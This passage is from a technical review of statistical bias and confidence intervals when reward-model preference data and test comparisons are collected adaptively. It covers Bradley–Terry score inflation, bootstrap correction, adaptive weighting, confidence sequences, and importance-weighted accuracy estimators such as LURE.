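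Hamilton and Tawn trace the problem to the schedule, the list of which items met in which round. Under random pairing the schedule is ancillary, meaning its probability distribution does not depend on the unknown scores. Analysts can then treat it as if it had been fixed before judging began. Under Swiss pairing, only the first round is ancillary. Later pairings depend on earlier results, which depend on the true scores, so items of similar quality meet more often. Firth's method normally relies on the schedule being ancillary. Without that, it would need to average over all the schedules that could have occurred, which is rarely practical.

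This is consistent with the likelihood argument in the previous section. If a random and an adaptive assessment produced the same comparisons and results, their maximum-likelihood scores would be identical. But adaptive pairing is more likely to produce comparisons and results that lead to exaggerated scores. For instance, when two excellent essays are compared, one has to win, and beating a strong opponent can push its estimated score very high. More comparisons between the two would correct this, but most assessments have few comparisons per essay.

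### Correcting the scores by simulation

Because the bias has no simple formula, Hamilton and Tawn estimated it with a bootstrap, a method that repeats an analysis on simulated data:

1. Fit scores to the real judgments.
2. Treat those scores as true and simulate the whole assessment again. Keep the original first round, then let the pairing rule respond to the simulated results.
3. Fit new scores to each simulated assessment.
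4. Calculate how far the simulated scores differ on average from the scores used to create them, and subtract that difference from the original scores.

For example, if an essay's fitted score is 3.0 and its average score in the simulations is 3.8, the estimated bias is 0.8 and the corrected score is 2.2. Hamilton and Tawn used 40 simulations for each correction and tested the bootstrap on 100 assessments for each combination of distribution and pairing method. The bias fell almost to zero in every combination, regardless of the initial penalty. The average absolute error also fell substantially with Swiss pairing, but with random pairing the bootstrap offered little advantage over an ordinary penalty.

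The bootstrap correction requires the exact pairing rule. Hamilton and Tawn could not apply it to the GCSE essays because the details of the adaptive algorithm were unavailable. Their successful tests used data generated by a Bradley–Terry model, so those tests do not show how well the correction works when human judgments depart from that model.

### Do the findings apply to reward models?

The classical Bradley–Terry model estimates a separate score for each response, while a reward model calculates scores from features of the text. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that preference datasets typically compare each response only once, so N responses provide N/2 comparisons. Estimating separate scores would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons. With one comparison each, every response would be either unbeaten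 or winless, and none would have a finite score without a penalty on large scores. A reward model avoids this problem by using the same parameters for every response. Statisticians call this approach Bradley–Terry regression, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) concludes that it describes reward modelling better than the classical model does.

A response that appears in only one comparison cannot keep winning and meeting stronger opponents, so the process that stretches essay scores does not carry over directly. The threefold stretching in the GCSE data is not a reasonable estimate of the error in a reward model, and the recommended α values have no direct equivalent for reward models.

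Adaptivity bias can still occur because the parameters are reused even when the responses are not. In the earlier example with two or three labellers, A's expected win rate was 0.728 instead of 0.7. Now suppose each label compares a new pair of responses that differ only in length. If labellers prefer the longer response 70 per cent of the time and the developer follows the same stopping rule, the estimated preference for length has the same bias. This example does not show how large the bias would be in a model with many parameters and thousands of labels.

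Internal measures of reliability seem to need the same caution in reward models. Like the SSR, a wide spread of scores or close agreement within an ensemble comes from the model's own fit, so it should not count as evidence of accuracy without independent data. Bramley and Vitello needed separate comparisons to expose the inflation. For a reward model, an audit set of randomly drawn comparisons, kept out of training and selection, could serve the same purpose.

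The bootstrap could in principle be adapted too. The developer would generate labels from the fitted reward model, rerun the whole selection loop and retrain the model, perhaps 40 times. This would need no extra human labels but a lot of computing, unless the developer retrained only the last layer. It would also miss an important source of error, the biases that arise when the model describes real preferences incorrectly, because the simulated labels would follow the model perfectly.

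Shared parameters create another problem, which does not arise in the same form when each essay has its own score. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, show that active selection can expose labeller biases that previously cancelled out. Suppose a language model judge chooses the longer response 10 percentage points too often on everyday questions and 10 points too rarely on coding questions. With equal numbers of each, the average error is zero. If the acquisition rule makes 80 per cent of the comparisons about coding, the average becomes 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10, or −6 points, and a reward model with one shared weight for length will learn to undervalue length. This error comes from selection shift rather than adaptivity bias.

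Du and colleagues model the judge's bias and choose comparisons that help separate it from human preferences. They tested this with 17 language-model judges on data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. Their method reduced the resulting policy's estimated shortfall by 29.1 per cent compared with a similar design that ignored the judge's bias when choosing comparisons. However, their theory shows that errors in the model of the bias can reverse this advantage.

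### Recent theory and designs

Most theoretical guarantees for Bradley–Terry scores still assume that comparison results do not affect which pairs are compared next. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) prove in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* that maximum-likelihood scores approach the true ones under a wide range of fixed schedules, and under random schedules that choose each pair independently. Neither case includes Swiss pairing or a typical acquisition rule. Some guarantees also require far more data than reward modelling can provide. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) describes one that requires at least (n log n)² repeated comparisons of each connected pair, or about 212,000 per pair for 100 items.

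Jayasinghe and colleagues, one of whom works for No More Marking, do allow adaptive pairing, under the conditions described in the previous section. They also propose replacing the SSR with posterior separation reliability, which is one minus the ratio of the scores' average posterior variance to the variance of their posterior means. In their simulations it rose as the rankings became more accurate. But it has the same structure as the SSR, with Bayesian estimates in place of the fitted scores and standard errors, so it still depends on the model being right. One of their acquisition rules chooses the comparisons expected to raise this kind of statistic the most. An independent check would be especially important there, because the comparisons would be chosen to raise the same measure used to judge the results.

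Efficiency trades off against keeping the schedule ancillary. In Zhao and Jun's analysis, the ideal allocation of comparisons depends on the true score differences, so a rule can approach it only by learning from labels. Shen and colleagues also tested a version of experimental design that gives up some of this information, considering only how much the responses' features differ and ignoring predicted preferences. If the features are fixed in advance, the labels cannot affect which comparisons this rule chooses, so it avoids adaptivity bias, though selection shift can still occur.

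A developer can also use old labels to plan a new batch, as Du and colleagues do in their theory. They use historical data to choose all the new comparisons before any new labels arrive, and they compute the final estimate only from labels that are independent of that history. The schedule for the new batch is then effectively fixed, but the historical labels are left out of the final fit.

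## Why do ordinary confidence intervals fail, and what can replace them?

If a developer repeatedly collected new data and calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval each time, 95 per cent of the intervals should contain the true value. The percentage that actually do is called the coverage. If adaptive selection lowers the coverage to 80 per cent, the developer's intervals will miss the true value four times as often as readers expect.

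Suppose a developer tests a finished reward model on 1,000 randomly drawn comparisons, and it agrees with the labellers on 750. The estimated accuracy is 75 per cent, with a standard error of 1.37 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 72.3 to 77.7 per cent. The factor is 1.96 because a normal distribution has 95 per cent of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. The interval is therefore reliable if the standardised error approximately follows a standard normal distribution. The standardised error is the estimate minus the true value, divided by the standard error.

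### The step that adaptivity breaks

For independent observations, the central limit theorem makes the standardised error approximately normal in large samples. A version for data collected step by step has two main conditions. First, each new error must average zero, given everything observed before it. Adaptive selection usually satisfies this condition, because the rule picks a comparison before anyone has labelled it. Second, the total information in the data must be nearly the same in every repetition, and adaptive selection can violate this condition.

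In linear regression, the information matrix is the sum of xxᵀ over all the inputs x. Lai and Wei proved in 1982 that least-squares estimates are approximately normal in large samples if this matrix is stable, meaning that it stays close to a matrix that does not depend on the data, as Ying, Khamaru and Zhang (2023) explain in *Adaptive Linear Estimating Equations*. Under an adaptive rule, early errors can determine how much data each option receives later. An option may get thousands of observations after a lucky start but only a few hundred after an unlucky one. The amount of information is then random and correlated with the errors, so the standardised error need not be normal, even if the estimate approaches the true value as the data grow.

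### A two-option experiment

Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, illustrate the problem with two identical options whose outcomes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The rule picks each option with probability 0.5 for the first half of the experiment, then picks whichever has the higher average at that point with probability 0.9 for the rest. In a million simulated experiments of a million observations each, the ordinary average for option 1 was too low.

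The bias arises for the reason Nie and colleagues described. Option 1's early observations make up 83 per cent of its final sample if it trails at halfway, but only 36 per cent if it leads, so unlucky early results count for more than lucky ones. When the number of observations T is large, the resulting bias is about −0.27/√T. This is only −0.00027 when T is a million, but the standard error shrinks at the same rate, so the bias stays at about 0.18 of the estimate's standard deviation however long the experiment runs.

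Biased estimates do not always reduce coverage. In this symmetric example, ordinary two-sided 95 per cent intervals still miss the true mean in about 5 per cent of large experiments, but the misses fall mostly on one side, depending on how the option was doing at halfway. About 97 per cent of the intervals that miss for option 1 lie entirely below the true mean if it trailed at halfway, and about 86 per cent lie entirely above if it led. A one-sided claim, such as "this option is worse than 0", can therefore be wrong much more often than its stated error rate.

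Inverse-probability weighting removes the bias. If the rule picked an option with probability e, this method multiplies its outcome by 1/e, adds up the results and divides by T. An outcome with a 10 per cent chance of entering the data counts ten times when it enters, so on average it counts once. T is fixed in advance, so it cannot be correlated with the outcomes.

However, the weighted estimate is much less precise in some runs than in others. The table shows the weights for option 1 and how much variance each round adds to the weighted total.

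| Stage | Selection probability | Inverse weight | Variance added | Adaptive weight | Variance added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Second half, after leading | 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1 |
| Second half, after trailing | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 3.16 | 1 |

With inverse weights, the variance averages 1.56 per round if the option leads at halfway and 6 if it trails. The estimates therefore follow a mixture of a narrow and a wide distribution, and this mixture has heavier tails than a normal distribution.

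Hadad and colleagues restore normality by making the variance predictable. In the simplest version of their method, shown in the last two columns, the weight is 1/√e instead of 1/e. Every round then adds the same variance, whichever option led. Dividing the weighted total by the sum of √e over all rounds gives an estimate of the mean. This divisor is random, so the estimate has a small bias, but in large samples the bias disappears and the standardised error becomes normal. The full method also uses a running guess at each option's mean to reduce variance, and a poor guess does not bias the individual scores.

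Coverage is worse when the rule reacts to results throughout the experiment. Hadad and colleagues ran simulations of up to 100,000 rounds with three options and a modified form of Thompson sampling, which picks each option with roughly the probability that it is the best. When the options were equally good or nearly so, ordinary intervals for the average contained the true average far less often than they should. Intervals from adaptive weighting had roughly correct coverage. Inverse weighting with a running guess but no adaptive weights was unbiased but had large errors and wide intervals. The normal approximation for the adaptively weighted estimates worked even for a clearly worse option with only about 50 observations.

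### What each remedy needs to know

The method of Hadad and colleagues needs the selection probability at every step, so the developer has to log it during collection. The probabilities must also stay above zero and not shrink too quickly. A developer using double Thompson sampling could estimate them by repeating the random draws many times before each choice. A rule that always takes the highest-ranked pair does not provide such probabilities. Analysts sometimes estimate them from how often the rule picked each option in the past, but Hadad and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee normally distributed estimates.

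The method also assumes the rule can pick each option repeatedly. Each pair may appear only once in a reward model's data, so an option would have to be a broader category of pairs, such as those with coding prompts. The developer could then estimate how often labellers prefer the longer response within that category, as long as the rule picks categories adaptively but draws comparisons at random within them.

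Weighted estimating equations extend the idea to regression by choosing parameters that make a weighted sum of the prediction errors equal zero. Lin, Khamaru and Wainwright (2025), in *Semi-parametric inference based on adaptively collected data*, developed a version for generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression. It requires known selection probabilities and inputs that indicate which of a few options the rule picked. The Bradley–Terry model is a form of logistic regression, but in a reward model its inputs are differences between feature vectors, so this theory does not apply directly.

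Ying and colleagues propose a method that does not need selection probabilities. When estimating an option's mean, they weight each observation by roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of observations of that option so far. Unlike the final count, which depends on future outcomes, this running count is known before the next outcome arrives, so each weighted error averages zero given the past. The weights are also chosen so that the total variance stabilises. The theory covers linear models with a fixed number of parameters, and they leave its extension to generalised linear models as an open question.

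Online debiasing also works when the analyst doesn't know the selection rule. The earlier simulation by Deshpande and colleagues showed that a standard correction of the lasso fails on adaptively collected data. Their online version starts from the lasso estimate θ̂ and adds the average of Mᵢxᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ̂), where yᵢ is the outcome for input xᵢ. The matrix Mᵢ adjusts for correlations between features. The analyst calculates it using only information available before yᵢ is observed, so the noise in yᵢ cannot influence Mᵢ. The analyst must know the order in which the data arrived and assume a linear model in which most parameters are zero. Ying and colleagues note that the remaining bias can disappear slowly.

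Ying and colleagues compared several methods in a simulated regression with 20 parameters, where the data were selected by an adaptive rule that mostly exploited earlier results. The table gives their coverage over 1,000 runs. The last column converts the volume of the 90 per cent confidence regions into an average width per parameter, relative to least squares.

| Method | Coverage at 80% | Coverage at 85% | Coverage at 90% | Relative width |
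|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 77.6% | 83.0% | 88.1% | 1.0 |
| Adaptive estimating equations | 80.5% | 86.1% | 91.0% | 1.5 |
| W-decorrelation, a form of online debiasing | 77.7% | 82.9% | 87.0% | 4.0 |
| Self-normalised bound | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.5 |

Least squares fell short of its target coverage by only about two percentage points, or roughly two standard errors for 1,000 runs. Adaptive estimating equations met the target but needed regions about 50 per cent wider in each dimension. W-decorrelation had much wider regions and no better coverage than least squares. In a separate simulation by Lin and colleagues with 950 adaptively chosen observations, the coverage of ordinary intervals was again consistently below target. None of these experiments used a reward model, so we can't infer from them how large the shortfall would be for one.

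Some acquisition rules may make special corrections unnecessary. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, reports that upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms, which pick the option with the highest plausible value, can support both valid inference and efficient exploration. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, list UCB among the procedures for which Lai and Wei's stability condition can fail. The review calls extending the positive results beyond bandit problems an important direction for future research.

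### Intervals for any stopping time

The normal intervals described so far are valid at a sample size chosen in advance. A developer who checks the interval after every batch and stops when the result looks clear has many chances to be misled. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size. With at least the stated probability, all of them contain the true value, so the developer can stop at any time, for any reason, and still have a valid interval.

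The self-normalised bound in the table is a confidence sequence that Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári published in 2011. For an ordinary average of N outcomes, it extends this far to each side:

half-width = (σ/N) × √[(N + λ) × ln((N + λ)/(λδ²))]

Here δ is the allowed error probability, σ bounds how widely the noise can vary, and λ is a positive constant chosen in advance. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a reward model agrees with a labeller, σ can be 0.5.

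With 1,000 labels, δ = 0.05 and λ = 100, the half-width is 4.8 percentage points, compared with 2.7 points for the ordinary interval in the earlier example. Reducing it to 2.7 points would take about 3,400 labels. The interval is wider partly because it uses the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have. Newer methods that estimate the variance from the data can give narrower intervals.

This confidence sequence also works when an adaptive rule decides how many observations to collect from each option, and it does not need the selection probabilities. The average may still be biased, but the interval is wide enough to allow for this. The interval does not correct selection shift, so it describes accuracy only for the mix of comparisons the rule selected. Hadad and colleagues recommend either confidence sequences or their adaptively weighted intervals for similar experiments. The weighted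 intervals are usually narrower, but they need logged probabilities and a fixed end point.

Repeated checking is also a problem for leaderboards, including those that rank reward models. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 test items. When analysts checked the results 200 times, standard methods with a nominal 5 per cent error rate made at least one false claim about the ranking in 30 to 51 per cent of runs, compared with 1.6 per cent for the paper's new method. With only one planned check, the standard methods were valid, with error rates of 3.3 and 3.6 per cent, so the repeated checking caused the extra errors.

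Khosravi and Huo's method measures evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler. To test whether model A is better than model B, the gambler starts with one unit of money and bets a fixed fraction of it on A before each item. With a fraction of 0.25, the money grows by 25 per cent when only A is correct, falls by 25 per cent when only B is correct, and otherwise stays the same. If A is no better than B, the gambler cannot expect to make a profit, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 units is therefore evidence at the 5 per cent level, whenever it happens. The full method averages bets of different sizes and combines the evidence from all pairs of models to control the error rate for the whole ranking.

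The method loses little power once a reasonable share of the items has been scored. On five of six real benchmarks, it certified at least as many differences as the strongest standard method at a planned look halfway through. It could suit a reward model leaderboard in which every model scores the same comparisons in random order, but it does not allow an algorithm to choose the items adaptively. Khosravi and Huo describe a method by Gu and colleagues (2026) that ranks language models from head-to-head comparisons and does allow the pairs to be chosen adaptively.

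### Intervals for a reward model's parameters

Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that a confidence interval for a reward model's parameters, or for the score difference between two responses, has to account for both the dependence that adaptive collection creates in the data and the possibility that the preference model is wrong. Recent theory usually deals with only part of this problem.

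*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) derives confidence intervals for reward scores while allowing labellers to differ in reliability. A developer can use these to test whether two responses have different scores, or to choose the response with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimate. However, the theory assumes that comparisons are independent and drawn from the same distribution, so it does not cover adaptively chosen queries. It also assumes that the score is a weighted sum of known features, such as the output of a pre-trained network without its last layer.

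Lu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback*, do allow adaptive pairs. Their algorithm compares a fixed list of language models on randomly arriving prompts. In the first stage, it either picks a random pair or, increasingly often, pairs the model that appears best for the prompt with a random opponent. In the second stage, it always does the latter. Lu and colleagues prove that the estimated parameters are approximately normal even though the choice of pairs depends on earlier answers.

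This result applies to a particular rule and requires every model to be the best one for a reasonable share of prompts. The proof also requires a very long first stage. With ten models, one label per round, and the exploration rate that Lu and colleagues derive for the case where any pair can be compared, the formula gives about 80 billion rounds before constants and logarithms. The method may work with far fewer rounds in practice. The setting also gives each language model its own parameters, whereas a reward model has to score new responses.

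Other theory covers broader classes of reward functions, but its bounds are very loose. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) bounds the sum of squared errors in the estimated Bradley–Terry score differences over all past comparisons by 2e × ln(N_R T/δ), where e is about 2.718, T is the number of rounds, and N_R measures how many different reward functions the model could represent. This bound holds in every round, even when the algorithm collects data greedily.

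The logarithm of N_R can be very large for a neural network. If it were one million, the bound after 100,000 comparisons would allow a typical error of about 7 in each score difference. Since a difference of 3 corresponds to a 95 per cent preference, an interval of that width would be useless. Such bounds can help to prove that an algorithm learns efficiently, but they do not necessarily give a developer a useful margin of error.

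The assumption of fixed features is also harder to justify for deep networks. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025), which covers both active and passive collection, treats the features as fixed but acknowledges that they may change during training. If a developer retrains the whole network after each batch, a last-layer weight no longer applies to the same feature as before. Different sets of weights can also produce identical scores, so an interval for an individual weight may have little meaning. Score differences are a better target, but an interval that accounts only for uncertainty in the last layer omits uncertainty about the features.

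If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the best-fitting scores depend on which pairs the acquisition rule selected, so it is also unclear what the interval should contain. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* defines the true scores as those whose predictions best match the real preference probabilities across all pairs of models, which does not depend on the acquisition rule. The paper's method corrects for errors in the Bradley–Terry model and allows adaptive selection, but its guarantees concern how well it chooses the best model for a prompt. The paper does not provide confidence intervals for the scores.

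### Intervals for the accuracy of a frozen reward model

An interval for the accuracy of a frozen reward model, whose weights no longer change, is much easier to calculate. The model's prediction for each pair of responses is fixed, and each new label either agrees with it or does not. If the developer draws an audit set at random from the target distribution, the ordinary interval from the start of this section is valid regardless of how adaptively the developer collected the training data, how many parameters the model has, or whether the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

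The developer must not use the audit labels for training, for selection, or for choosing which model to freeze. Comparisons from the same prompt are likely to give similar results, so if the audit set contains several per prompt, the developer should treat each prompt as the independent unit when calculating the interval. The developer should either fix the number of labels in advance or use a confidence sequence.

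Testing two frozen reward models on the same comparisons measures the difference in their accuracy more precisely than testing them on separate sets. Suppose the models disagree on 100 of 1,000 comparisons, and the first is right on 60 of those and the second on the other 40. The first is more accurate by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1 point. If both models were around 75 per cent accurate, testing them on separate sets of 1,000 comparisons would give a standard error of about 1.9 points.

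The simple interval applies only to the model version the developer froze. After retraining, the developer has to score the audit set again, but can reuse the human labels if they have not influenced the new model. If the test set was actively chosen, the developer needs both a weighted accuracy estimate and a suitable interval.

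## What does held-out accuracy measure when the test pairs were actively chosen?

Held-out accuracy estimates how often a reward model agrees with labellers on comparisons like those in the test set. If an acquisition rule chose the test comparisons, this estimate may differ from accuracy on the target distribution by many percentage points. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes this dependence explicit by defining accuracy only for a stated set of prompts and distribution of response pairs. A developer can often correct the estimate by weighting the test comparisons, but only if the rule could have picked any comparison and the developer knows the selection probabilities. A random audit set needs no such weighting.

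### What a random split protects against

A random split stops a reward model from scoring well by memorising the test labels, but the test comparisons still have the same selection shift as the training data.

In *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth distinguish overfitting bias, which comes from testing a model on the labels used to fit it, from statistical bias, which comes from labelled cases that do not represent the population. Holding out data removes only the overfitting bias. They checked 15 highly cited papers on active learning with neural networks and found that two mentioned the statistical bias and none corrected it.

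*Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) examines the same problem in cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data at random, trains on one part and tests on the rest. Leave-one-out cross-validation gives an almost unbiased estimate of the error on future cases if they come from the same distribution as the data. It loses this property under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. The paper lists active learning as one cause of such shifts.

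In one simulation, the 150 training points were centred on x = 1 and the future cases on x = 2. Ordinary cross-validation chose settings with an average error of 0.356 on the future cases, about five times the 0.069 that the best settings would have achieved. Weighted cross-validation chose settings with an average error of 0.077. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) still describes the choice of model and settings as an often overlooked part of evaluation under distribution shift.

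### How the mix can reverse a ranking

The figures in this example are invented. The target distribution contains 80 per cent clear pairs and 20 per cent near-ties, used loosely here to mean pairs on which up to three-quarters of labellers agree. Reward model A agrees with the labels on 90 per cent of clear pairs and 60 per cent of near-ties, so its accuracy on the target distribution is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60, or 84 per cent. Reward model B scores 86 per cent on clear pairs and 70 per cent on near-ties.

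| Test set | Clear pairs | Near-ties | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target distribution | 80% | 20% | 84.0% | 82.8% |
| Chosen by a rule that seeks near-ties | 30% | 70% | 69.0% | 74.8% |
| Chosen by a rule that seeks wide quality gaps | 95% | 5% | 88.5% | 85.2% |

Selecting near-ties understates model A's accuracy by 15 points, while selecting pairs with wide gaps overstates it by 4.5 points. Model B also scores higher than model A on the near-tie set, although model A is more accurate on the target distribution. This reversal occurs whenever near-ties make up more than about 29 per cent of the test set. Collecting more labels in the same way would only make the developer more confident in the wrong model.

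A real reward model's accuracy can vary widely between kinds of comparison. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, groups test comparisons by how much better the labeller considered the preferred response. The helpfulness reward model was right on 80.7 per cent of the "significantly better" pairs, 67.5 per cent of the "better" pairs, 60.9 per cent of the "slightly better" pairs and 54.7 per cent of those rated "negligibly better" or "unsure". Its overall accuracy was 63.2 per cent. Changing the mix of these four groups could therefore move the overall figure anywhere between 54.7 and 80.7 per cent.

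Rankings can also depend on the type of prompt. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) measured how often reward models scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. On a set of maths problems, InternLM2-7B-Reward did so 73 per cent of the time and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B 70 per cent, but on a set of coding problems InternLM2 managed 44 per cent and Skywork 52 per cent. Neither study tested an acquisition rule, but one that favoured coding prompts could plausibly change which of these two models looked better.

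### The ceiling set by noisy labels

Inconsistent labels limit the accuracy that even a perfect reward model can reach. If p is the probability that a labeller prefers the better response in a comparison, the maximum accuracy on a test set is the average of p over its comparisons.

Suppose p is 0.95 for every clear pair in the example and 0.75 for every near-tie. A perfect reward model would then score 91 per cent on the target distribution and 81 per cent on the set chosen by the rule that seeks near-ties, so it would appear 10 points worse on the chosen set.

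Noisy labels also shrink the measured differences between models. If the labeller chooses the better response in a share p of the near-ties and a model does so in a share a, the model's expected accuracy on them is ap + (1 − a)(1 − p), because it also gets credit when both it and the labeller choose the worse response. With p = 0.75, model A's 60 per cent accuracy means that it identifies the better response 70 per cent of the time, and model B's 70 per cent accuracy means that it does so 90 per cent of the time. A real difference of 20 points is therefore measured as 10. With p = 0.55, it would be measured as only 2.

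The *Llama 2* report attributes the lower accuracy on similar responses partly to the subjectivity of the labellers, who also agreed less on those pairs. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) used ten reward models and also found that the original label matched GPT-4's more often when the average score difference between two responses was larger. This is weaker evidence about the ceiling, since GPT-4 and the reward models may share some errors.

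A developer can estimate the ceiling by asking two people to label each comparison independently. If each person picks the more popular response with probability p, they will agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 62.5 per cent when p is 0.75. An agreement rate of g therefore implies a ceiling of (1 + √(2g − 1))/2. If p varies between comparisons, this formula gives an upper limit on the average ceiling. Some public datasets already have several labels per comparison, including MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, all of which *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses.

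### Weighting the test comparisons

To correct the mix, the developer gives each comparison an importance weight, equal to its share of the target distribution divided by its share of the selected data. In the set with 70 per cent near-ties, clear pairs have a weight of 0.8/0.3, or 2.67, and near-ties have a weight of 0.2/0.7, or 0.286. The weighted accuracy is

weighted accuracy = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

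where wᵢ is the weight of comparison i, and cᵢ is 1 if the reward model agrees with the label and 0 if it does not.

Suppose the test set has 300 clear pairs, each weighted 2.67, and 700 near-ties, each weighted 0.286, so that the weights add up to 1,000. Model A is right on 270 clear pairs, which contribute 270 × 2.67, or 720, and on 420 near-ties, which contribute 420 × 0.286, or 120. Its weighted accuracy is therefore 840/1,000, or 84 per cent. The same calculation gives 82.8 per cent for model B, which restores the correct ranking.

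The method works because the selected shares cancel out. If a kind of comparison makes up a share s of the selected data and a share t of the target, weighting it by t/s makes it contribute in proportion to s × (t/s) = t. Sugiyama and colleagues proved that weighting the test results this way makes leave-one-out cross-validation almost unbiased again. Their proof covers any measure of error, including a count of right and wrong answers. It assumes that the weights are known and finite, that the draws are independent, and that labellers would judge a comparison the same way whether or not the rule selected it. The draws are not independent when earlier labels influence which comparisons are selected later.

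Weighting has a cost in precision, because a few heavily weighted labels can dominate the result. A formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish gives the approximate effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the example, Kish's formula gives 1,000²/2,190, so the 1,000 selected labels give about as much precision as 457 random ones. The standard error for model A would be about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for 1,000 random labels. Kish's formula is a rule of thumb because it depends only on the weights. It overstates the standard error here because the heavily weighted comparisons are the clear pairs, on which the results vary less. If the developer treats the numbers of clear pairs and near-ties as fixed, the standard error is 1.4 points.

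Weighting by group also assumes that the selected near-ties are typical of all near-ties. If the rule selects near-ties with long responses more often than other near-ties, the two weights do not correct for this. The developer needs to know each group's share of the target distribution, so the groups must be defined by something available for unlabelled comparisons, such as an earlier model's predictions. Weights based on each comparison's selection probability do not require groups.

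### Weights for sampling without replacement

An acquisition rule usually removes a comparison from the pool once someone has labelled it, and may change the probabilities of the others after each label. The levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE), which Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth introduced in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, handles both complications. For a pool of N comparisons and M picks, it estimates accuracy as

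estimated accuracy = (1/M) × Σ vₘcₘ

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1]

Here m is the position of the pick, and qₘ is the probability that the rule chose that comparison from those still in the pool. Before pick m, N − m + 1 comparisons are left, so a random choice would pick each with probability 1/(N − m + 1). If qₘ equals this, the bracket is zero and the weight is 1. The weight is higher if the comparison was less likely to be picked than under random choice, and lower if it was more likely. The factor (N − M)/(N − m) reduces the adjustment as the developer labels more of the pool, and every weight is 1 once the whole pool is labelled.

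A plain importance weight, 1/(Nqₘ), does not allow for the shrinking pool. Suppose a reward model is right on all four comparisons in a pool, and the developer picks two at random. The first has a plain weight of 1/(4 × 1/4), or 1, and the second has a weight of 1/(4 × 1/3), or 0.75. Averaging the two gives an estimated accuracy of 87.5 per cent instead of 100. The second pick can represent only the three comparisons still in the pool, so the estimate needs an extra term for the one already removed. Dividing by the sum of the weights would fix this example but would not work in general, because if the rule picks difficult comparisons first, those that remain are easier than the original pool.

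Farquhar and his co-authors first built a simpler estimator, PURE, which adds the earlier results back in. PURE is unbiased but gives early picks too much influence, and LURE corrects this. The table shows the weights when a rule picks two comparisons from a pool of four, either uniformly at random or with probability 0.4 for the first pick and 0.2 for the second.

| Method | Random, pick 1 | Random, pick 2 | Active, pick 1 | Active, pick 2 |
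|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain importance weight | 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| PURE | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1.25 |
| LURE | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.67 |

For the first active pick, the LURE weight is 1 + (2/3) × [1/(4 × 0.4) − 1], or 0.75. For the second, it is 1 + (2/2) × [1/(3 × 0.2) − 1], or 1.67. If the reward model agrees with both labels, the estimated accuracy is the average of these weights, 121 per cent. An unbiased estimate can take impossible values because it only has to be correct on average over repeated selections. With many labels, the weights usually average close to 1, so the problem is small. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate between 0 and 100 per cent but introduces a small bias.

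LURE remains unbiased when earlier labels influence later picks, so it corrects both selection shift and adaptivity bias in the accuracy estimate. The proof requires the developer to fix the number of picks in advance. It doesn't provide a confidence interval, and an ordinary confidence interval can fail for the reasons described in the previous section.

The calculation is simpler in a system like that of Melikidze and colleagues, where every prompt contributes one of 435 possible pairs. Each prompt is then a separate pool from which one pair is picked, and the LURE weight reduces to 1/(435q). A developer could use this weight to estimate accuracy on randomly chosen pairs from the same prompts, as long as the selection rule gave every pair some chance of being picked.

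Farquhar and his co-authors tested LURE on trained models that they kept fixed. In one experiment, they trained a neural network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, then chose test images with a randomised version of BALD, the information-gain rule. To make the problem harder, they used a dataset with 100 times as many zeros as nines and gave a tenth of the training images random labels. LURE and PURE removed the upward bias of the unweighted average and had similar or lower variance. On images of clothing, the bias was small and all the estimates varied widely.

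Another experiment tested a linear model on a pool of 101 points, using a rule that favoured points far from those already chosen. The unweighted estimate was again biased. LURE was unbiased but had high variance, because the rule did not concentrate on the points where the model made large errors.

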